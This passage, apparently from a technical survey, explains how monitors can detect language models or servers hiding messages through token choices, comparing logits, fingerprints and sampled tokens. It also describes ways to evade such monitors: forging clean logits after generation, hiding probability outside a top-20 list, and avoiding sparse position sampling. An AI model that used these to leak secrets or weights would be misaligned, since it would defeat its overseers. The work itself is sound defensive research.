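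A total variation of 1 percent is consistent with Yu and colleagues' 0.0012 bits. Moving one percentage point from *tea* to *coffee* gives a KL divergence of about 0.0004 bits. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so occasional larger differences quickly raise the average divergence.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times, batched with different sets of other prompts, to see which token probabilities varied most. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. Larger batches produced more noise. The amount of noise was similar on all four types of accelerator they tested and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

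Fu and colleagues trace this pattern to the step that turns logits into probabilities, since the noise in the logits is about the same everywhere. A small change in one token's logit changes its probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)$ times as much. If the logit rises by 0.04, a probability of 0.5 rises by about 0.01, but a probability of 0.99 rises by only about 0.0004.

The noise is greatest at steps where the model's next-token entropy is high, which are also the steps that can carry most of a message. Comparing each step with steps of similar entropy in honest text would be fairer than using one alarm level for all of them.

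**Reducing the noise**

Token probabilities vary less between programs and serving setups in FP16 than in BF16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 keeps three more binary digits of precision. *Relax* (2026) reports that switching from BF16 to FP16 reduced the average difference in a token's log-probability between two programs from 0.0122 to 0.0016 for a 4-billion-parameter model. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) measured the difference over whole answers, where the BF16 errors accumulate, and found it about 24 times smaller in FP16. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the standard deviation of the top token's probability across serving setups on a set of math problems was 0.2 to 0.45 percentage points in BF16 and less than 0.1 in FP16.

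Software can also remove the noise completely by adding numbers in a fixed order, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes. With this software, two different programs produced bit-for-bit identical probabilities, even though one split the model over four GPUs and the other did not split it. The monitor then needs no statistics, because any difference is a fault or a message. But the server and the monitor both have to run the special software, and Yu and colleagues note that such matching has to be rebuilt for each model and type of GPU. Most monitors will probably have to tolerate some noise for now.

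### Calibrating on honest traffic

Karvonen and colleagues describe a practical way to decide how much noise to tolerate. The monitor first generates text on machines it trusts, using the settings the server is supposed to use. It scores each token by how far it departs from the reference and averages the scores over a batch of tokens. It then sets the alarm threshold at a level that these trusted batches rarely exceed. Their main score uses the sampler's seed, but the same procedure works for surprisal or the divergence between logits.

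The honest text should cover every configuration the monitor is meant to accept. Karvonen and colleagues pooled runs from two types of GPU, with the model on one GPU or split across four, and collected roughly a million tokens per configuration. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 percent. They counted a batch as suspicious only if it differed from the reference more than the honest batches did, so they never flagged a server for matching the reference unusually well.

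Deciding which differences to accept is difficult. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, runs that used HuggingFace's software instead of vLLM, a common serving program, were about as noisy as runs with a compressed KV cache. Karvonen and colleagues left the HuggingFace runs out of the main pool, but they leave it to the user to decide whether such a difference is noise or worth flagging. Even without those runs, the pool for this model was so broad that their standard score did not detect small real deviations, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

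They also suggest a simpler approach, in which the monitor slightly disturbs a single reference setup, for example by compressing the cache, and treats any difference up to the resulting level as honest. This avoids having to list every legitimate configuration, but I would be cautious about using it for steganography. In Yu and colleagues' figures, compressing the cache can produce a difference of 0.005 or 0.75 bits per token, depending on which layers are included. An alarm level set at the larger figure would allow 375 hidden bits in a 500-token answer.

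Setting a threshold that rarely gives false alarms also requires a lot of honest text. Karvonen and colleagues used 2,000 prompts. If none of 2,000 honest answers exceeds a threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 670, at 95 percent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million honest answers, none of them above the threshold. A service that sends a million answers a day would have 10,000 false alarms a day at a rate of 1 percent, and one a day at a rate of one in a million. Fitting a curve to the honest scores and extrapolating needs fewer answers, but the curve has to be right in the region with the least data.

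### How many tokens the monitor needs

If the monitor has only the tokens, it can use a running total to work out how much text it needs. Suppose it knows the distribution $m$ that the suspect's tokens follow when messages are being sent. For each token $i$, it adds $\ln(m_i/p_i)$ to the total. If the tokens come from $m$, the total rises by an average of $D(m\,\|\,p)$ nats per token. If they come from the reference $p$, the probability of the whole text under $m$ divided by its probability under $p$ has an average of 1, so the chance that this ratio ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

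The monitor can therefore raise the alarm when the total reaches $\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate it is willing to accept. The number of tokens this takes is about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D(m\,\|\,p)}$$

For a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the numerator is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits. In the earlier example with two groups of tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, each token gave 0.74 bits of evidence, so the monitor would need about 27 tokens. At 0.001 bits per token, it would need about 20,000.

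These figures are typical, not guaranteed. In the two-group example, the total reaches the threshold after 27 tokens if at least 14 of them come from the unlikely group, which happens exactly half of the time when the suspect is sending random bits. To catch about 95 percent of such texts, the monitor would need around 53 tokens. Lowering the false-alarm rate takes relatively little extra text, because the number of tokens needed depends only on the logarithm of that rate. Going from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles the text required.

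To use this rule, the monitor must know $m$, which it usually does not. The monitor could instead try many candidate rules and divide the false-alarm rate among them. With a million candidates, it would need 54 tokens instead of 27. Trying every possible 256-bit key would take only about 375 tokens, but no computer could carry out the search, so the practical limit is computing power rather than the amount of text.

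The rule also assumes that honest tokens follow $p$ exactly, which matters most for weak signals. If a hidden message contributes only 0.001 bits per token, its signal is about as large as the numerical noise between two programs running the same weights. A test for one specific rule can still work if the noise does not favor the same tokens as that rule. A test for any departure from the reference cannot distinguish the message from the noise, and with enough text, even an honest server will trigger the alarm. Fleshman gives the example that someone with both versions of a model can distinguish text generated in 64-bit precision from text generated in BF16, given enough of it. For a weak signal, improving the match between the reference and the server therefore comes before collecting more tokens.

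### Messages, users and servers

The monitor can add up the evidence for each answer, each user or the whole server, and the best choice depends on how the sender spreads out the hidden message. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 uses the two-group rule and the rest are honest. If the monitor looks only at the overall frequency of tokens from the unlikely group, it needs more than 15 million tokens, because the honest answers dilute the signal. If it tests each answer separately, around 27 tokens from an answer that uses the rule may be enough.

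A sender could instead hide so little in each answer that no single answer looks suspicious. At 0.001 bits per token, a typical detection would take 40 answers of 500 tokens. A monitor that adds up the evidence by user would detect this if all 40 answers went to one account, but if the sender spread them across 40 accounts, only the total for the server would show it.

The monitor should look at individual messages to catch a leaked password, which fits in a single answer. For stolen weights, which take a very large number of tokens, it makes more sense to look at users and servers. Doing all three is best, since splitting the false-alarm rate equally between them increases the text needed by only about 8 percent.

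The honest traffic used for calibration has to be grouped in the same way as the traffic being tested. Karvonen and colleagues built their batches by drawing tokens at random from many texts, which averages out differences in subject matter. Those differences remain in a real message, because its tokens share a subject. Karvonen and colleagues note, for instance, that a list of consecutive numbers has much lower surprisal than a list of random ones, even when the sampler works correctly in both cases. A threshold set using shuffled tokens would therefore produce too many false alarms on individual messages.

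### When no honest reference exists

Calibration requires honest text, which Anwar and colleagues say is not available for a model's written reasoning. Building a reference for honest reasoning would require knowing which reasoning contains no hidden content, but hidden content is what the monitor is meant to detect. Reasoning also varies a great deal between models and training methods, so a reference from one model may not suit another. Anwar and colleagues show a strangely worded passage from OpenAI's o3 model and say it is unclear whether it is encoded reasoning or harmless.

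Their alternative measures how much a text helps two readers: the Receiver, which can decode any hidden message, and the Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. For each reader, let $I$ be the improvement in its score on some task when it sees the text, compared with when it does not. The steganographic gap is

$$\Delta = I_{\text{Receiver}} - I_{\text{Sentinel}}$$

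They usually divide this by $I_{\text{Receiver}}$, so that 1 means only the Receiver benefits and 0 means both benefit equally.

In one experiment, a model learned to track a series of coin flips using the code words *Sun* or *East* for heads and *Moon* or *West* for tails. Seeing the reasoning raised this model's accuracy by 0.52. The normalized gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel trained on the same task without code words, 0.29 for one that had learned only *Sun* and *Moon*, and about zero when the model served as its own Sentinel.

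Another experiment tested whether the measure would give a false alarm. The model summarized loan applications and learned to reveal the applicant's nationality through a positive or negative tone. Nationality is hidden in the sense that the summary never mentions it, but any reader can pick up on tone, and the measure showed no positive gap.

To use this measure, the monitor must be able to show the text to both readers and score what they do with it, and the hidden content must affect performance on the test. The result also depends on the task and on which model serves as the Sentinel. When Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters in some reasoning but left the numbers alone, the gap was close to zero for solving math problems and large for noticing remarks about being tested. With a weaker model as the Sentinel, the gap was sometimes negative, because the weaker model benefited more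 from reading ordinary reasoning. So the monitor still has to choose a trusted model for comparison, though that model's word choices no longer need to match the suspect's.

The objection is strongest when training may have taught the model to encode its reasoning. An exact copy of the weights is useless as a reference, because it would encode its reasoning the same way and the divergence would be zero. The model would diverge from an earlier checkpoint, but, as Ray objected, any successful training would cause that. The steganographic gap is well suited to this case, because the model is also the receiver, and the monitor can run it.

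If the concern is a hijacked server, the objection mostly disappears. The monitor does not have to decide which texts are innocent, because honest text is by definition whatever the approved weights and an honest sampler produce, and the monitor can generate as much of it as needed. The steganographic gap is harder to use in this case, because the monitor cannot test the receiver, who is an outsider with a secret key, and because a fragment of stolen weights would not improve anyone's score on a task.

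The Qwen Pilot Team ran an experiment that nearly combines the two approaches. After finding the positions where the base model and the fine-tuned model disagreed, the team let the base model write answers but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the fine-tuned model's choices. The base model's accuracy gradually rose to the fine-tuned model's level. The base model could evidently use those tokens, which suggests that they were not in a private code. The test does not rule out a code, though, because the fine-tuned model kept choosing some of the later tokens and could have decoded a message in the earlier ones. A monitor could still follow the same sequence, first finding unusual positions with a comparison that takes little compute, then interpreting them by testing whether the tokens are useful. Anwar and colleagues likewise suggest using statistical comparison as an initial screen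 and saving their own method for cases that need closer study.

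## Comparing the full next-token distributions

Given a reference model and an alarm level, a monitor with access to the suspect's next-token probabilities can measure how far they are from the reference's at every token. This distance is easy to compute, but it is hard to know where the suspect's probabilities came from and to decide whether a large difference has an innocent explanation.

### The procedure

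The server logs the context, the answer, the temperature and any cut-off on unlikely tokens. It should log tokens instead of text, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way. When Westphal and colleagues turned Wikipedia passages into tokens, back into text and into tokens again, 7.8 percent of Llama's token positions changed.

The monitor then feeds the whole sequence to the reference in one pass. At each position, the reference predicts the next token from the tokens before it in that sequence. If the suspect wrote *tea* where the reference favored *coffee*, the reference still receives *tea* as context for the next step, so both models always predict from the same text. If each model wrote its own answer, the texts would diverge at the first different token, and later differences between the distributions would mostly reflect the different contexts.

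Next, the monitor applies the server's temperature and cut-off to the reference's logits. But if a server keeps only the two most likely tokens, a rounding error might swap the second and third. The suspect would then give some probability to a token that the reference excludes, and the KL divergence would be infinite.

*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, describes a way to check the cut-off separately. The server records which tokens it kept, and the auditor finds the smallest total change to the recomputed logits that would make those the top tokens. With the breakfast logits of 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0, if the server recorded *tea* and *milk*, the smallest change would be 0.69, which is too large to be a rounding error. If the recorded set passes this check, the monitor can restrict both models to it before computing the divergence. For a server that always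 picks the top token, the set has one member, and the same check separates near-ties from real disagreements.

The sum of the per-token distances over a text is an upper bound on how much hidden information the text can carry, as explained earlier, but their average can miss a message that occupies only a few positions. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault in which the sampler picked randomly between the two most likely tokens one time in 100. On a 30-billion-parameter model, averaging their seed-based scores failed to detect the fault. Keeping only the most extreme 0.01 percent of scores and setting the rest to zero detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. A monitor can compute both the average and this extreme-score statistic from the same distances.

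### Choosing a distance

The table compares five measures in the breakfast example, where the reference gives *tea*, *coffee*, *milk* and *juice* probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. $Q$ is the suspect's distribution and $P$ is the reference's. The entropy gap is the reference's entropy minus the suspect's. Divergences and entropy gaps are in bits.

| Suspect's probabilities | $D(Q\,\Vert\,P)$ | $D(P\,\Vert\,Q)$ | Total variation | Entropy gap | Same top token |
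|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49, 0.26, 0.125, 0.125 (noise) | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | −0.01 | Yes |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 (sure of *tea*) | 0.81 | 1.59 | 0.47 | 1.51 | Yes |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 (sure of *milk*) | 2.73 | 4.07 | 0.845 | 1.51 | No |
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0.125 (*tea* and *milk* swapped) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | No |

$D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is the best default because it limits how much hidden information a text can carry. It also keeps numerical noise small relative to the signal. When the suspect is sure of *milk*, the divergence is more than 6,000 times the divergence from noise, whereas the total variation is only about 85 times the total variation from noise.

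$D(P\,\|\,Q)$ depends heavily on tokens to which the suspect assigns very low probability. If the three probabilities of 0.01 in the *milk* row fell to 0.0001, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ would rise from 4.07 to about 9.9 bits, while $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ would rise only from 2.73 to 3.00. Some studies average the two directions, but the average has the same problem when the suspect puts nearly all its probability on one token. Twice the average is still an upper bound on $D(Q\,\|\,P)$, though a loose one.

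Total variation never exceeds 1, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average, but it does not give a limit on the number of hidden bits. Checking whether the top tokens agree requires very little data, but it misses the suspect model that is sure of *tea* and counts a flipped near-tie as a full disagreement.

The entropy gap is the most direct measure of sharp logits, meaning that the suspect is much more certain than the reference. It misses the swap in the last row entirely. It is most useful as one part of the divergence:

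$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \big[H(P)-H(Q)\big] + \big[S-H(P)\big]$$

$S$ is the expected surprisal when tokens are drawn from the suspect's probabilities, $\sum_i q_i \log_2(1/p_i)$. The first bracket is the entropy gap, and the second is $S$ minus the expected surprisal of honest text. The brackets are 1.51 and −0.70 for the suspect that is sure of *tea*, and 1.51 and 1.22 for the one that is sure of *milk*.

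When the hidden messages require tokens in the same proportions as the reference model's distribution, the second bracket averages zero and the entropy gap accounts for all of the divergence. The second bracket is negative when a model has simply become more confident in the reference's most likely tokens. Recording the two brackets separately therefore gives the monitor an early hint about what caused the divergence.

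### When the server returns only the top 20

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, storing every probability for a 500-token answer takes 128 megabytes, so a server may return only the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. The monitor can treat all the other tokens as a single category and compute the divergence over 21 categories.

If the suspect model puts nearly all its probability on one token, this loses very little, because that token is on the list and the monitor can look up its probability under the reference model, however low it is.

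The loss is larger when the unlisted tokens still have some probability. Suppose they total 5 percent, which the reference spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens. The suspect could put all 5 percent on one of them without changing any of the 21 numbers. The hidden part of the divergence would be $0.05 \times \log_2 1000$, or about 0.5 bits per token, enough to hide about 250 bits in a 500-token answer. The simplest remedy is to have the server sample only from the tokens it lists.

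### LOGIC

*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a comparison of this kind that Inference.net developed for its network of GPUs owned by outside operators. The company is concerned that operators might save money by running a smaller or compressed model. Each operator returns the top log-probabilities for every token it generates. The top 20 take up 25 to 31 bytes per token after compression.

The verifier picks ten positions in the answer at random, recomputes the reference's top log-probabilities there, and keeps the tokens that appear on both lists. It then pools these tokens' log-probabilities from each list and compares the two pools with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

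Singh accepts an operator whose p-value is 0.95 or above. Honest operators running a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had p-values above 0.999 on two types of GPU. Operators running the same model in 8-bit form had p-values of about 0.150, and those running a 1-billion-parameter model had p-values of about 0.006.

These p-values are not false-alarm rates. The test works here because both pools come from the same positions, so an honest operator's numbers match almost exactly. With independent samples, an honest operator's p-value would fall below 0.95 about 95 percent of the time. The usual threshold of 0.05 would have accepted the 8-bit model, so the cut-off has to be calibrated on honest traffic.

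The method would need changes to detect hidden messages. Pooling discards which token had which probability. In the swapped example above, both pools contain 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so the test finds no difference even though the divergence is 0.75 bits. LOGIC also tracks the correlation between matching pairs of log-probabilities, which would reveal the swap. But keeping only the tokens on both lists can discard the most suspicious case, where the suspect model gives nearly all its probability to a token that is not on the reference's list.

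Sampling ten positions is enough to detect the wrong model because using the wrong model affects every token. If a message changed only 10 positions in a 500-token answer, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 82 percent of the time. A monitor meant to catch short hidden messages should therefore score every position.

### TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR compare activations, the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its logits, so they require more access than the grey-box monitor considered so far has. The server sends a compressed record of its activations, called a fingerprint, and the verifier recomputes it from the same text. TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025) records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer.

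Karvonen and colleagues developed Activation-DiFR. The server and the verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving the distances between activations. The verifier measures the distance between the two resulting short lists.

Each detector's score is its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, counting only thresholds with at most 1 percent false alarms. On the 30-billion-parameter model, Activation-DiFR scored 0.985 at detecting 4-bit weights with two tokens and 1.000 with four. It needed 16 tokens to reach 0.998 at detecting a compressed KV cache, which is a smaller change.

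TOPLOC needed more data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy. To reach 0.999 on the compressed cache with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, TOPLOC used 0.625 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR used 0.312. When the larger model's server and verifier used different GPUs, TOPLOC used 32 bytes per token and Activation-DiFR used 7.25. Singh objects that TOPLOC checks only how a server processes the prompt, so an operator could switch to a cheaper model for the answer, but Karvonen and colleagues tested TOPLOC on generated tokens.

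Neither method checks the sampler. With 16 tokens, Activation-DiFR scored 0.506 when the server used the wrong seed and 0.507 when it used the wrong temperature, which is no better than guessing, because the activations depend on the weights and the preceding text but not on how the server chose that text. A server could write any text, run it through the approved model afterward, and send perfect fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues call such fingerprints proof of reconstructability rather than proof that the model generated the text, and Rinberg and colleagues make the same criticism of LOGIC.

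### Where the logits came from

The same weakness affects any logits that a suspect server reports. The server could generate text with a modified model, then run a clean copy over that text and report the clean copy's logits. The monitor would then find no divergence beyond numerical noise.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that faking fingerprints requires running the approved model, so it doesn't help an operator who cheats to save computing power. This argument is convincing for a marketplace like Inference.net's, but it doesn't apply to steganography. Someone stealing weights or passwords isn't trying to save computing power, and running a model over finished text takes much less of it than generating the text.

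Logits reported by a suspect server can therefore provide evidence against it, but they cannot clear it. If the suspect is the model, the monitor can avoid this problem by getting a copy of the weights and running both the suspect model and the reference model over the logged text on its own hardware. It still has to trust that the text was generated with these weights. If the suspect is the server, the monitor needs a recording device outside the server's control, or it has to rely on the tokens instead of the logits.

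The monitor should also avoid revealing to the server which answers it will check. Karvonen and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can check that each token was the top choice at temperature zero, but a dishonest provider could behave correctly only on temperature-zero requests. It is safer to sample from ordinary traffic after the server has handed over its records.

### Innocent causes of sharp logits

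The suspect model may put nearly all its probability on one token where the reference model spreads it across several plausible ones. If the logits are genuine, the most common innocent cause is fine-tuning. For example, a model that has learned a house style may always write *large* where the base model would sometimes write *big*.

Quoting usually causes no gap, because both models can confidently copy a passage that is in their context. A gap appears if the suspect memorized the passage in training and the reference did not, or if the log omits a document that was in the suspect's context. A plan can also cause a gap if the suspect worked out its answer in a reasoning section that the log omits, because the reference has to predict the answer without that reasoning. Adding the missing text to the reference's context removes this cause. But if the plan exists only in the suspect's activations,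 as when a model selects a rhyme before it begins the line, there is no text to add.

Serving bugs can look even more like a hidden message. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from appearing and went unnoticed for weeks. In the breakfast example, blocking *tea* leaves *coffee*, *milk* and *juice* at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a divergence of 1 bit. Encoding a hidden bit by ruling out *tea* would produce the same distribution.

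**Checking where the gap appears**

It is useful to first group positions by the reference's entropy. Where the reference is nearly certain, the suspect's entropy can't be much lower. If the gap between the two entropies grows with the reference's entropy throughout the text, something is determining most of the choices that the reference leaves open. By contrast, the Qwen Pilot Team found that reinforcement learning that doesn't teach steganography tends to leave the distributions at most positions largely unchanged.

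The monitor can then compare the meanings of the candidate tokens. If the suspect model puts nearly all its probability on *coffee* rather than *tea*, knowledge or a plan can explain it, because the choice changes the claim about what someone drinks. Knowledge or a plan rarely explains an equally strong preference for *large* over *big*, since the two words mean nearly the same thing.

Both a learned style and a hidden message can make the suspect model's next-token distribution sharper than the reference model's, but a style favors the same word each time, while a message switches between words. If the monitor averages the suspect's probabilities over many similar contexts, a style's sharpness remains, as does the effect of a bug that blocks the top token. A well-hidden message averages out to something close to the reference distribution.

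**Changing the secret**

If the monitor can run the suspect and is worried about a particular secret in the prompt, it can replace the secret and rerun the suspect over the same answer. This gives the distributions $r_h$ from the earlier identity, so the monitor can directly compute $I$, the information that the token carries about the secret.

If a model assigns *tea* a probability of 97 percent whatever the secret is, its divergence from the reference is 0.81 bits, but $I$ is zero. In the earlier example, where the hidden bit determines whether the next word is *tea* or one of the other three drinks, the divergence and $I$ are both 1 bit. $I$ therefore distinguishes the two causes even though the divergences are similar.

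The monitor should make the same replacements in the reference's prompt, since an honest answer may also depend on the secret. This is the most direct reply to Ray's objection that training changes all of a model's predictions, because it excludes changes unrelated to the secret. Its main limit is that the monitor can vary only the inputs it knows about, so it would not find a message that training had stored in the weights.

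### Measurements on models trained to hide data

The most detailed measurements come from Westphal and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama and Ministral models to leak a secret from the prompt. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's activations, to recover the hidden bits. The fine-tuned and base models looked similar in the intermediate layers. At the final layer, the probes were 95 to 100 percent accurate on the fine-tuned models for most encodings, compared with around 60 percent on the base models.

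The result also held when Westphal and colleagues replaced a quarter of the models' training data with ordinary instructions. Accuracy was at least 96 percent in 15 of 16 configurations. In another control, they scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could decode the secret from the text. Probes for individual bits then did better on the hiding models than on the base model in only three of eight cases. Probes for the secret itself still did better on the hiding models, except on the fully fine-tuned Ministral.

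Unlike a comparison of probabilities, these probes require the monitor to have the activations and a set of known secrets to train on. To predict individual bits, the monitor must also know the encoding. However, a model computes its logits directly from the final layer's activations, so some of what the probes detected there is probably also visible in the logits.

Westphal and colleagues compared the output distributions with the clean model's. For 20 prompts, they had both models write 32 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and averaged the KL divergence in the two directions. They describe the increase as within the range of heavy fine-tuning and conclude that comparing distributions is not enough. But they did not measure an innocent fine-tune of the same models, so the experiment does not show whether a monitor could have told the two apart. Their description also suggests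 that each model continued its own text. If so, the two models were predicting from different contexts at many of the later positions.

Their other results suggest a large divergence. At a temperature of 0.7, the models with mixed training got 94 to 99 percent of the hidden bits right in 15 of 16 configurations. By the earlier identity, getting 97 percent of random, evenly split bits right requires at least 0.8 bits of divergence per token, nearly six times the 0.14 bits that Yu and colleagues measured for an honest reinforcement-learning fine-tune on math. The comparison is rough because an honest supervised fine-tune or a fully compressed model may also diverge by much more than 0.14 bits.

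The bit accuracy hardly changed between temperature zero and 0.7. Westphal and colleagues say this is because training moved probability onto the correct group of tokens, not onto one token. A monitor that looked only for near-certainty in a single token could miss this shift. A better sign would be that many of the reference model's likely tokens had lost nearly all their probability.

The hiding models also got worse at ordinary tasks. Ministral models trained only to hide data, with a light form of fine-tuning called LoRA, lost 10 to 19 percentage points on standard benchmarks, depending on the encoding. With mixed training they lost 3 to 5 points. The losses were largest on tasks that need exact symbols or formatting, where few continuations are acceptable. This fits the earlier example, in which a message displaced a token with a probability of 0.99. With crude schemes like these, the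 monitor should therefore also check positions where the reference had only one good option.

*Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) accounts for innocent fine-tunes more carefully. It trains models on a mixture of hidden messages, mathematical reasoning and ordinary instructions, then tests whether a detector set to give few false alarms still works. The detector uses a cautious rule that covers all layers and gives up some sensitivity, because wrongly flagging an innocent fine-tuned model is a serious error. A fair test of the logit comparison would need the same kind of control, with the clean model, the model trained to hide messages and an innocent fine-tune all scored on the same text.

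## Testing the sampled tokens when the suspect's logits are hidden

If a server returns only text, or reports logits that the monitor doesn't trust, the monitor can still run the reference model over the logged tokens. At each position $t$ it then has the reference's distribution $p_t$ and the one token $x_t$ that the suspect produced. A single token is weak evidence, because an honest sampler can occasionally produce almost any token. Over hundreds of positions, though, the monitor can compare how often each kind of token appears in the text with how often an honest sampler would have produced it.

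Token-likelihood tests can detect only $D(m\,\|\,p)$, the difference that remains after averaging over messages and keys, so they catch careless encodings but miss those that preserve the distribution. Their sensitivity also depends on the reference model. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding*, describe an early method by Wayner that copied the character statistics of an ordinary file. Its output resisted statistical attacks but was meaningless, so a monitor with a language model would detect it within a few words.

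### Average surprisal

The simplest test compares the text's total surprisal with what honest text would have. Let $s_t$ be the surprisal of the token at position $t$, $H_t$ the reference's entropy there, and $V_t$ the variance of an honest token's surprisal:

$$V_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{p_{t,i}}\right)^2 - H_t^2, \qquad z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t V_t}}$$

For honest text, $z$ averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Among honest texts of reasonable length, only about one in a few million has a $z$ above 5.

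Suppose a sender assigns one of the four two-bit strings to each drink in the breakfast example. If the message bits are random, the four drinks become equally common, and the average surprisal rises from 1.75 to 2.25 bits. The variance for honest tokens is $3.75 - 1.75^2 = 0.6875$, a standard deviation of about 0.83 bits. After $n$ tokens, the expected score is

$$z \approx \frac{0.5\,n}{0.83\sqrt{n}} \approx 0.60\sqrt{n}$$

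This gives an average $z$ of about 12 after 400 tokens and about 5 after 69. Because $z$ varies from text to text, about half of the 69-token texts would fall short of 5, and detecting 95 percent of texts at that threshold would take about 120 tokens per text.

No other test on the same tokens does better against this particular code than adding up their surprisal. The evidence from each token is $\log_2(m_i/p_i)$, which here equals the token's surprisal minus 2, so the total evidence is the total surprisal minus 2 per token.

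Fixed-length codes like this one were common in early text steganography. Yang and colleagues criticize two earlier systems for ignoring the differences in probability between candidate words, which made the text poor and easy to detect.

Raising the temperature flattens a model's choices in much the same way. Karvonen and colleagues measured average surprisal, which they call cross-entropy, and found that it rose from about 0.51 to 0.62 nats per token when Llama 3.1 8B ran at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The surprisal of honest tokens had a standard deviation of about 0.93 nats, so reaching a $z$ of 5 would take roughly 1,600 tokens. On their 30-billion-parameter model, this test detected the same temperature change, which their standard seed-based score missed.

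Their version does not subtract the entropy at each position, so its scores depend on the text's subject. Subtracting it removes most of this effect, because the monitor then compares each token with the choices that were open at that position. This makes it safer to test single messages.

The monitor should also treat large negative scores as suspicious, because a sender that always avoids unlikely tokens lowers the average surprisal.

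### Ranks and counts

Changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average, as in the earlier example where the suspect never produced *juice* and produced *milk* twice as often. The monitor can find such a change by sorting the reference's predictions at each position from most to least likely and counting how often the suspect's token has each rank $r$. If $p_{t,(r)}$ is the probability of the $r$-th most likely token and $N_r$ is the number of times the suspect chose it,

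$$z_r = \frac{N_r - \sum_t p_{t,(r)}}{\sqrt{\sum_t p_{t,(r)}\,(1-p_{t,(r)})}}$$

An honest sampler would choose *juice*, the fourth-ranked token, about 50 times in 400 tokens. If it never appears, its $z$ is about −7.6. For the two-bit code, *tea* appears 100 times instead of 200, so its $z$ is −10. That is slightly weaker than the $z$ of 12 from average surprisal, because counting one rank leaves out which tokens replaced *tea*.

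When some ranks never appear, the sender has often used only a short list of words. Yang and colleagues' method keeps the $m$ most likely words at each step, for example eight possible words after "I". If the reference gives 20 percent of its probability to words outside the list at each step, an honest sampler has about a one in a million chance of avoiding them all for 62 tokens. But many ordinary servers also discard unlikely tokens, so the monitor has to apply the server's cut-off to the reference first and then look for a list shorter than the server's settings allow.

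**Probabilities rounded to powers of one half**

Yang and colleagues assign each word on the list a string of bits using a Huffman code, which gives likely words shorter strings. This produces more natural text than a fixed-length code does, but it still distorts the probabilities. If the message bits are random, a word with an $L$-bit string appears with probability $2^{-L}$, so every probability becomes a power of one half.

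In the breakfast example this causes no distortion at all, because 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 are already powers of one half. If there were only two words, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the code would make both 0.5. The divergence is then

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.029 \text{ bits}$$

A test that counted the first word would need about 600 tokens to reach a $z$ of 5 in absolute value.

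The distortion is much larger where the reference is confident. If the list has at least two words, each word's string has at least one bit, so no word can appear more than half of the time. When the reference gives its top word a probability of 0.95, an honest sampler picks a different word 5% of the time, while this code does so at least 50% of the time.

In the Llama 2 text that Gaure and colleagues collected, one token had at least 95 percent of the probability at about 40 percent of positions, so 50 tokens of such text would contain about 20 of these positions. Ordinary sampling would pick a token other than the top one at 10 or more of them in about one text in 90 million, while a Huffman code would do so in more than half of texts. Checking how often the top token is chosen at these positions can therefore expose a Huffman code with far less text than the overall average requires.

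The $z$-score can be misleading when counts are small, though. Suppose a text has only six such positions and the suspect departs from the top token at three of them. The formula gives a $z$ of about 5 in absolute value, which would normally mean a probability of one in millions, but the exact binomial probability is about one in 450. For rare events, the monitor should calculate the exact probability or simulate honest samples, and keep the $z$-score for larger counts.

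### The randomized probability integral transform

Counting ranks gives many separate numbers, one for each rank. The randomized probability integral transform turns each token into a single number that has the same distribution at every position, whatever the context. The monitor puts the possible tokens in some order, lays their probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, finds the segment belonging to the suspect's token, and picks a random point within it:

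$$u_t = \sum_{i \text{ before } x_t} p_{t,i} + v_t\, p_{t,x_t}$$

Here $v_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that the monitor draws itself. In the breakfast example, *tea* maps to a random number between 0 and 0.5, *coffee* to one between 0.5 and 0.75, *milk* to one between 0.75 and 0.875, and *juice* to one between 0.875 and 1.

This reverses the inverse probability transform that some samplers use. An honest sampler chooses each segment with probability equal to its length, and the monitor then picks a point uniformly at random within that segment. The resulting values are therefore uniform between 0 and 1 and independent across positions. This holds whether a position has one obvious continuation or thousands of possible ones, so the monitor can pool every position of every text.

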